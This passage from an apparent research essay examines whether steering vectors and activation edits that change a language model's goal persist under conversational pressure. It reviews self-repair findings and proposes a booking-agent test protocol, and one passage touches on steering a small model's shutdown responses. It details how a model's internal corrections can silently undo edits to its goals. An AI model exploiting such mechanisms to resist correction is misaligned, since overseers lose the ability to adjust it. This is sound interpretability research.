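The old behaviour can also come back inside the network, without the model writing anything like "wait, that's off topic". McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found this in a 7-billion-parameter language model completing factual sentences. When they replaced one attention layer's output with its output on a different prompt, removing its contribution to the answer, a later attention layer contributed more than usual.

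Some later MLP layers also helped. They normally push down the most likely answer, but they pushed it down less when the attention layer no longer supported it. For layers in the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost support.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, saw the same thing on ordinary text when they disabled single attention heads. If a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next token, but disabling it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up the other 0.3. In their models, the amount made up varied a lot from token to token, and sometimes the score ended up higher than before the head was disabled.

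Part of the repair happens without a backup mechanism. Just before the output, the model divides the activation by a measure of its size. Removing a component usually makes the activation smaller, so the division boosts everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this may account for 30% of the repair.

These experiments tested removal, so they apply most directly to edits that delete a direction or disable a component. For example, a researcher might remove whatever seems to make a model favour independence, and later layers might then produce the same preference. The model would revert while still writing fluently, and the transcript would not show why.

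A layer can also cancel part of what the layer just before it added. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that layers tend to do this in five of seven open-weight model families. Doubling a layer's output made the next layer oppose it more strongly.

How much of an addition survives depends on its direction. If the next layer responds to a small change Δ by adding λΔ, the total becomes

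Δ + λΔ = (1 + λ)Δ

The change disappears in one layer when λ = −1, passes through when λ = 0, and grows by half when λ = 0.5. Patrawala and colleagues found strong groups of directions near −1 and near 0.5. They suggest that steering often needs very large vectors because it has to overcome the correction that occurs when λ is negative, though they didn't test steering. If they are right, a vector's size where it enters the network overstates the change that reaches later layers, which would make the factors of 77 and 26 less alarming.

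This silent compensation happens while the model processes each token, so it should make an edit look weak from the first word. By itself, it doesn't explain why an edit fades over ten turns. Compensation may still be linked to context length. In Patrawala and colleagues' long documents, every extra 1,000 tokens of context was associated with about one more pair of neighbouring layers in which the second opposed the first. Nobody has checked whether this increase gradually weakens a steering vector.

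Even a visible recovery may be incomplete. When steering pushed Llama-3.3-70B off topic, the latents that McKenzie and colleagues had linked to self-correction were 4.4 times as active as in answers that had never gone wrong. After the model returned to the user's question, they were still 2.1 times as active. The steering was still on, and the model may still have been counteracting it.

### When the layers keep an edit in place

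The same kind of correction could also protect an edit. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) found regions around natural activations, which they call *basins*, where layers spread neighbouring points apart less than elsewhere. A small push leaves an activation in its basin, where later layers may largely correct the change. A larger push can move the activation into another basin, where the same process would tend to keep it.

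Llama 3 8B Instruct was found to have one basin in its activation space for refusing and another for complying. The model was asked why the sky is blue, and only the first token of its reply was steered into the refusal basin. It refused, and the activations at later tokens also fell in that basin without further steering.

This is a clearer case of an edit outlasting its cause than adding a vector at every token. It also suggests that where a push leaves the activation can matter more than the size of the push. When Finlayson and colleagues steered English text towards Chinese, aiming for the Chinese basin at each token worked slightly better than using the best fixed strength. On text from a new source, it reduced the share of tokens in the wrong script from 8.2% to 6.6%.

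As with other one-time edits, the opening words alone may have kept the refusal going. The model had also already learned to refuse. An unfamiliar goal may have no basin, in which case every layer might pull the activation back towards something more familiar.

### What each outcome supports

| Outcome | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Holds while applied | At this strength, the edit outweighs the pressure | Whether the old disposition has changed at all |
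| Holds after removal | The cache or the text now carries the behaviour | Whether the model uses it as a goal or just continues the text |
| Reverts | The pressure or the model's own corrections outweigh what is left of the edit | Whether a natural disposition of equal strength would have held |
| Collapses | The edit and the model's processing don't work together at this strength | Whether a gentler edit would have lasted, and how deep it would have been |

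The second row describes the most persistence an activation edit can have. A language model of this kind keeps only the text and the cache between tokens, so if someone ends the steering and clears both, the next conversation starts with the unedited model. The useful question is whether the edit has left a value in the cache that later computation uses as a goal, as the puzzle model used its edited state, or just a record of having said certain words.

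Weight edits stay in the first row unless someone restores the old weights. That makes them convenient, but even a year of stable behaviour from an edited model would only show how it behaves while the edit is active. Researchers could test a weight edit in the same way as steering by restoring the old weights partway through a conversation while keeping the text and cache.

If a model returns to its original goal after the user gives it a good reason, that is weak evidence that the edit didn't change the goal itself, because a model that really had the new goal might also respond to that reason. The evidence is stronger when the model reverts after neutral text that leaves a comparable natural preference unchanged.

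## How would one test an edited goal under pressure?

One way is to give a language model a job, edit what it tries to achieve in that job, and put edited and unedited copies through the same conversations. The protocol below does this with a model that books business trips.

The design takes its mix of conditions from Liscio and colleagues. Counting turns until a model gives way comes from *Time-To-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025), which measured how long models stick to correct answers when users challenge them. The separation of pressure from good reasons follows *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026). The booking task, the half-reversion point and the combination of diagnostic steps are new proposals, and all the numbers for the booking model are invented.

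### The goal and the edit

The model can search for fares, compare routes and buy tickets. Each task offers a cheap, slow trip and a fast, expensive one, both sensible choices. One edit should make the model try to minimize cost, and the other should make it try to minimize travel time. Both edits should be tested because the model's baseline bias will probably help one of them, and because CAA can ruin the text in one direction and leave it fluent in the other.

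To make the steering vector, the researchers collect booking transcripts in which an agent minimises either cost or time, with the same travellers and destinations in both sets. They add the resulting CAA vector at a middle layer to every token the model writes. On separate practice tasks, they look for the lowest strength at which the model books the cheap trip 80% of the time, then keep that strength throughout. They do the same for the fast trip with the vector reversed.

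A model could still pick the cheaper of two tickets out of habit rather than because it has a goal of saving money. In some tasks, therefore, the cheap flight sells out just before the model can buy it, and the only way left to save money is to take a train to another airport. A model that is trying to save money should look for that route. In other tasks, one trip is both cheaper and faster. A competent agent should book it whichever goal it has, so failures on these tasks suggest that the edit has damaged the model's ability.

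### What to compare it with

| Arm | What the researchers do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Edited | Add the vector for saving money or for saving time | This is the edit under test |
| Unedited | Leave the model alone | Unedited models drift and give way too |
| Prompted | State the same goal in the system prompt | The edit may do no better than an instruction |
| Natural preference | Use an unedited model that already favours the target as strongly | An edit needn't hold better than a preference from training |
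| Random | Add a random vector of the same length | Any large disturbance may change the model's choices |

The prompted and natural-preference arms should start by booking the cheap trip 80% of the time, as the edited arm does, since a method with a larger initial margin will seem to resist pressure better. Researchers can reach that rate by adjusting the wording of the prompt and, for the natural preference, by widening the price gap for the unedited model. The match is imperfect because a bigger saving is also a better reason to refuse the user. A different model that already favours cheap trips at ordinary prices would avoid that problem, but it would differ in other ways.

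A random vector may also be too easy a comparison. Shih and colleagues found that a vector for the wrong task worked at least as well as the right one in Qwen, so a vector for an unrelated concept, such as formality, should go through the same tests.

Every arm of the experiment should get the same user messages, written in advance. Li and colleagues did this with nine models and eight kinds of follow-up, including appeals to experts, appeals to emotion, rudeness and false agreement. A simulated user who reacts to each reply would be more realistic but would send different messages to different arms, so it is better suited to a smaller second experiment.

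### Three kinds of pressure

The researchers should vary the following separately:

- **Opposing turns.** The user argues against the target for 16 turns. In a matching set of conversations, the user sends 16 neutral messages of the same length, so the difference between the two sets isn't due to length.
- **Neutral length.** Before the booking task, the user pastes in 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 tokens of unrelated documents and doesn't argue.
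- **Reasoning length.** The model reasons for about 500, 2,000 or 10,000 tokens before it books, again with no opposition. The researchers should set the length, because a model left to choose would probably reason longest on the hardest tasks.

The neutral messages should also change the subject as abruptly as the opposing ones do. Li and colleagues found that a sudden change of topic between user messages sharply raised the risk of a wrong answer. If the neutral messages jumped between topics more than the opposing ones, the opposing messages could look less harmful than they are.

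### What to measure

After each turn, the researchers make six copies of the conversation. They give five of the copies one new booking task each, then discard them so the tests don't become part of the conversation. In the sixth, they ask the model what it is trying to achieve for the traveller. A model might book expensive flights but say it wants to save money, or the reverse.

*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) scored actions by counting a steered model's tool calls in 50 agent scenarios, over 1,800 runs in total. The unsteered model made no tool calls in 38% of the scenarios. For at least one trait, stronger steering suppressed behaviour without adding proactive steps. The booking test should therefore record failures to book separately. Otherwise, an edit that stops the model from buying expensive tickets could pass because the model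 buys nothing.

The test should present each pair of trips in both orders. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) reports four cases in which steering changed a small model's answer from staying on to stopping. In all four, the unsteered model already favored stopping when the same two answers came in the opposite order. Steering made the model's answers consistent across the two orders, which is a much smaller change than a new attitude to shutdown.

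A judge that doesn't know the target should score fluency, with a separate check for phrases that repeat within a sentence. The main result is retention, the share of the initial gap between the edited and unedited models that remains under pressure. Researchers should report it with the share of runs that collapsed.

### The half-reversion point

The *half-reversion point* is the number of opposing turns after which half the runs have reverted. It includes only runs that start on the target side, just as Li and colleagues kept only conversations in which the first answer was correct. If h_t is the share of the remaining runs that revert at turn t, the share still holding after t turns is

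S(t) = (1 − h_1)(1 − h_2) … (1 − h_t)

If 10% of the remaining runs revert at each turn, 53% still hold the edited goal after six turns and 48% after seven, so the half-reversion point is seven. If fewer than half have reverted by turn 16, the result is "more than 16". Li and colleagues similarly treat conversations that outlast their eight turns as known only to last more than eight.

Requiring at least three of five sampled bookings to be expensive after each of two consecutive turns makes it less likely that a chance booking is mistaken for a reverted goal. If a model's preference never changed and each booking had an independent 20% chance of being expensive, this rule would wrongly count only about 5% of runs as reverted over 16 turns. Counting a run as reverted at its first expensive booking would wrongly count 59% of runs within four turns, even with one booking per turn.

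Researchers should count collapsed runs separately, because dropping them assumes that they would have reverted at the same rate as the others. One way to do this is to plot the shares of runs that are holding, have reverted and have collapsed after each turn. The plot also shows whether an edit fails steadily or fails in many runs at the first objection, which a single number wouldn't show.

The most useful comparison is with the half-reversion point of the natural-preference arm. The ordinary unedited arm is a poor comparison because few of its runs start with the cheap trip, and those will tend to be the ones where the saving was unusually large. Retention is calculated from all the runs, so it avoids this problem.

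### Giving in or changing its mind for a good reason

A model that changes its booking hasn't necessarily yielded to pressure. Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called PERSIST around this distinction, although it tests whether an assistant keeps track of the *user's* preferences, not whether the assistant keeps a goal of its own. Its dialogues average 13 turns and have three phases:

- **Anchoring** (about three turns) establishes what the user prefers.
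- **Fluctuation** (about four turns) adds vague or temporary hints.
- **Confrontation** (about six turns) applies one of six main kinds of pressure: authority, conformity, emotion, urgency, returning a favour or the user's relationship with the assistant.

The booking test can use the same phases. During Anchoring, the model books three ordinary trips, so its edited goal shows up in the transcript. During Fluctuation, the traveller mentions that yesterday's flight was tiring. During Confrontation, she says that the head of travel always flies direct, that all her colleagues do too, or that she'll be upset if the model refuses. None of these remarks contains new information about the trip.

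PERSIST accepts a change when the user has clearly changed their mind, and Zhang and colleagues test such reversals separately. A test of an edited goal also needs to separate new facts that bear on the goal from pleas. Suppose the traveller says the cheap ticket has a luggage fee that makes it the more expensive one. A model trying to save money should switch tickets, so switching would be evidence for the goal. If the model switches in 85% of runs after hearing about the fee and 15% after a plea, it is responding to the price. If the figures are 20% and 15%, the edit looks more like a fixed push towards whichever ticket first seemed cheap.

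Suppose the traveller says she'll miss an important meeting if she takes the slow route. This is a good reason to give up some of the saving, so the researchers should compare the edited model with the natural-preference arm instead of counting every switch as a failure. They should also label each message as a fact, a reason or mere pressure before they see any results. Zhang and colleagues likewise fixed what counted as acceptable behaviour before they tested any model.

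It would also help to run some conversations without Anchoring. When pressure came before any preference was established, Zhang and colleagues' own system wrongly updated its record in 20.9% of cases, compared with 11.6% after Anchoring. If an edited goal also holds much less well without those first three bookings, it probably depends on the transcript.

### Switching the edit off midway

After turn eight, the researchers make three copies of each edited conversation. In the first, they leave the edit on. In the second, they turn it off but keep the key-value cache. In the third, they turn it off and recompute the cache from the same text. They then give all three copies the same new tasks. To check the method, they can also recompute the cache with the edit on, which should reproduce the original cache apart from rounding.

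"Reverts" in the table means that the model returns to the booking rate of an unedited model after the same user messages.

| Edit off, old cache | Edit off, recomputed cache | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Still saves money | Still saves money | The text is enough to carry the behaviour |
| Still saves money | Reverts | The altered cache carries it |
| Reverts | Reverts | The model needs a continuing push |
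| Reverts | Still saves money | The old cache may disrupt the unedited model, so check fluency and repeat the test |

The same comparison could help to answer the question that Zhu and Zhu left open about how their brief edits last.

Even if the cache carries the behaviour, the model may only be continuing a pattern. The sold-out flights are a better test. If the model with the old cache looks for the train, while the one with the recomputed cache just buys the cheapest ticket left on the page, then the old cache would contain something that works more like a goal. Subtracting the vector at a later layer is less informative, because it could also remove a value that the model has stored but not yet used.

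Researchers can run the same test on the prompted arm by deleting the system prompt after turn eight and recomputing the cache from the remaining conversation.

### Giving the steered text to an unsteered model

Recomputing the whole cache without the edit is the same as giving the full conversation to an unsteered copy of the model. A second version of this test can show what makes a model revert partway through its reasoning. Researchers can cut the steered reasoning at fixed points, such as 500 and 2,000 tokens, and have a steered and an unsteered copy each continue it several times. This adapts a test in which McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered model the start of an off-topic answer.

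If the unsteered copy goes back to fast trips more often, the steering was preventing a reversion that the text allows. If both copies go back equally often, the steering is no longer adding much to the effect of the text. If the steered copy goes back more often, the steering itself may be triggering the correction, which would be some evidence that the model detects the steering.

The cuts should come from a random sample of runs, because runs known to have reverted may contain unusual text. The unsteered copy should also continue reasoning from unedited runs that were already heading for the cheap trip. Without that comparison, a return to fast trips might just reflect how often the model switches from the cheap trip to a fast one without any edit.

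### How many runs?

To estimate a rate p to within a margin E at 95% confidence, the researchers need about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / E²

independent responses. McKenzie and colleagues' rate of successful restarts was 3.8%. Estimating a rate like that to within one percentage point takes 1.96² × 0.038 × 0.962 / 0.01², or about 1,400 responses.

An edited goal that never reverts in 300 independent runs could still have a true reversion rate of about 1%. At a rate of 1%, the chance of seeing no reversions in those runs is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

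Estimating retention takes more data than estimating a single rate because retention combines four rates. Suppose pressure lowers the edited model's share of cheap bookings from 80% to 60%, and the unedited model's from 40% to 30%. The gap between the models shrinks from 40 points to 30, so retention is 30/40 = 0.75. With 300 independent choices behind each percentage, the margin of error is about ±0.23, too wide to distinguish an edit that has lost half its effect from one that has lost almost none. Reducing it to ±0.1 would take about 1,600 choices per percentage. Using five test bookings per run helps, but not as much as doing five times as many runs.

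The turns in a conversation aren't independent, because the model reads its earlier replies and the user's earlier arguments each time it answers. If it reverts at turn three and stays that way until turn ten, that is closer to one failure than to eight. With m turns in each of n conversations and a correlation of ρ between turns, the data are worth roughly

nm / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent observations. At a correlation of 0.5, 300 conversations of ten turns are worth about 545 observations, not 3,000. Li and colleagues allow for this by grouping their errors by conversation. Zhang and colleagues average the turns within each dialogue first and then calculate the error across dialogues.

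Conversations about the same trip aren't fully independent either. Liscio and colleagues ran 25 conversations for each combination of model, method and condition on a value trade-off, but these covered only five different decisions. Running 300 different trips once each would show more about how widely an edit holds than running 30 trips ten times each.

With 300 trips, five arms, both directions of the edit, and both opposing and neutral messages, the main comparison takes 6,000 conversations. That's about twice as many as Liscio and colleagues ran, and theirs were shorter. Starting with only the edited, unedited and natural-preference arms would cut the number to 3,600. A pilot of a few dozen conversations should come first, because if the edited model is looping by turn five, the strength or the vector needs to change before either version is run.
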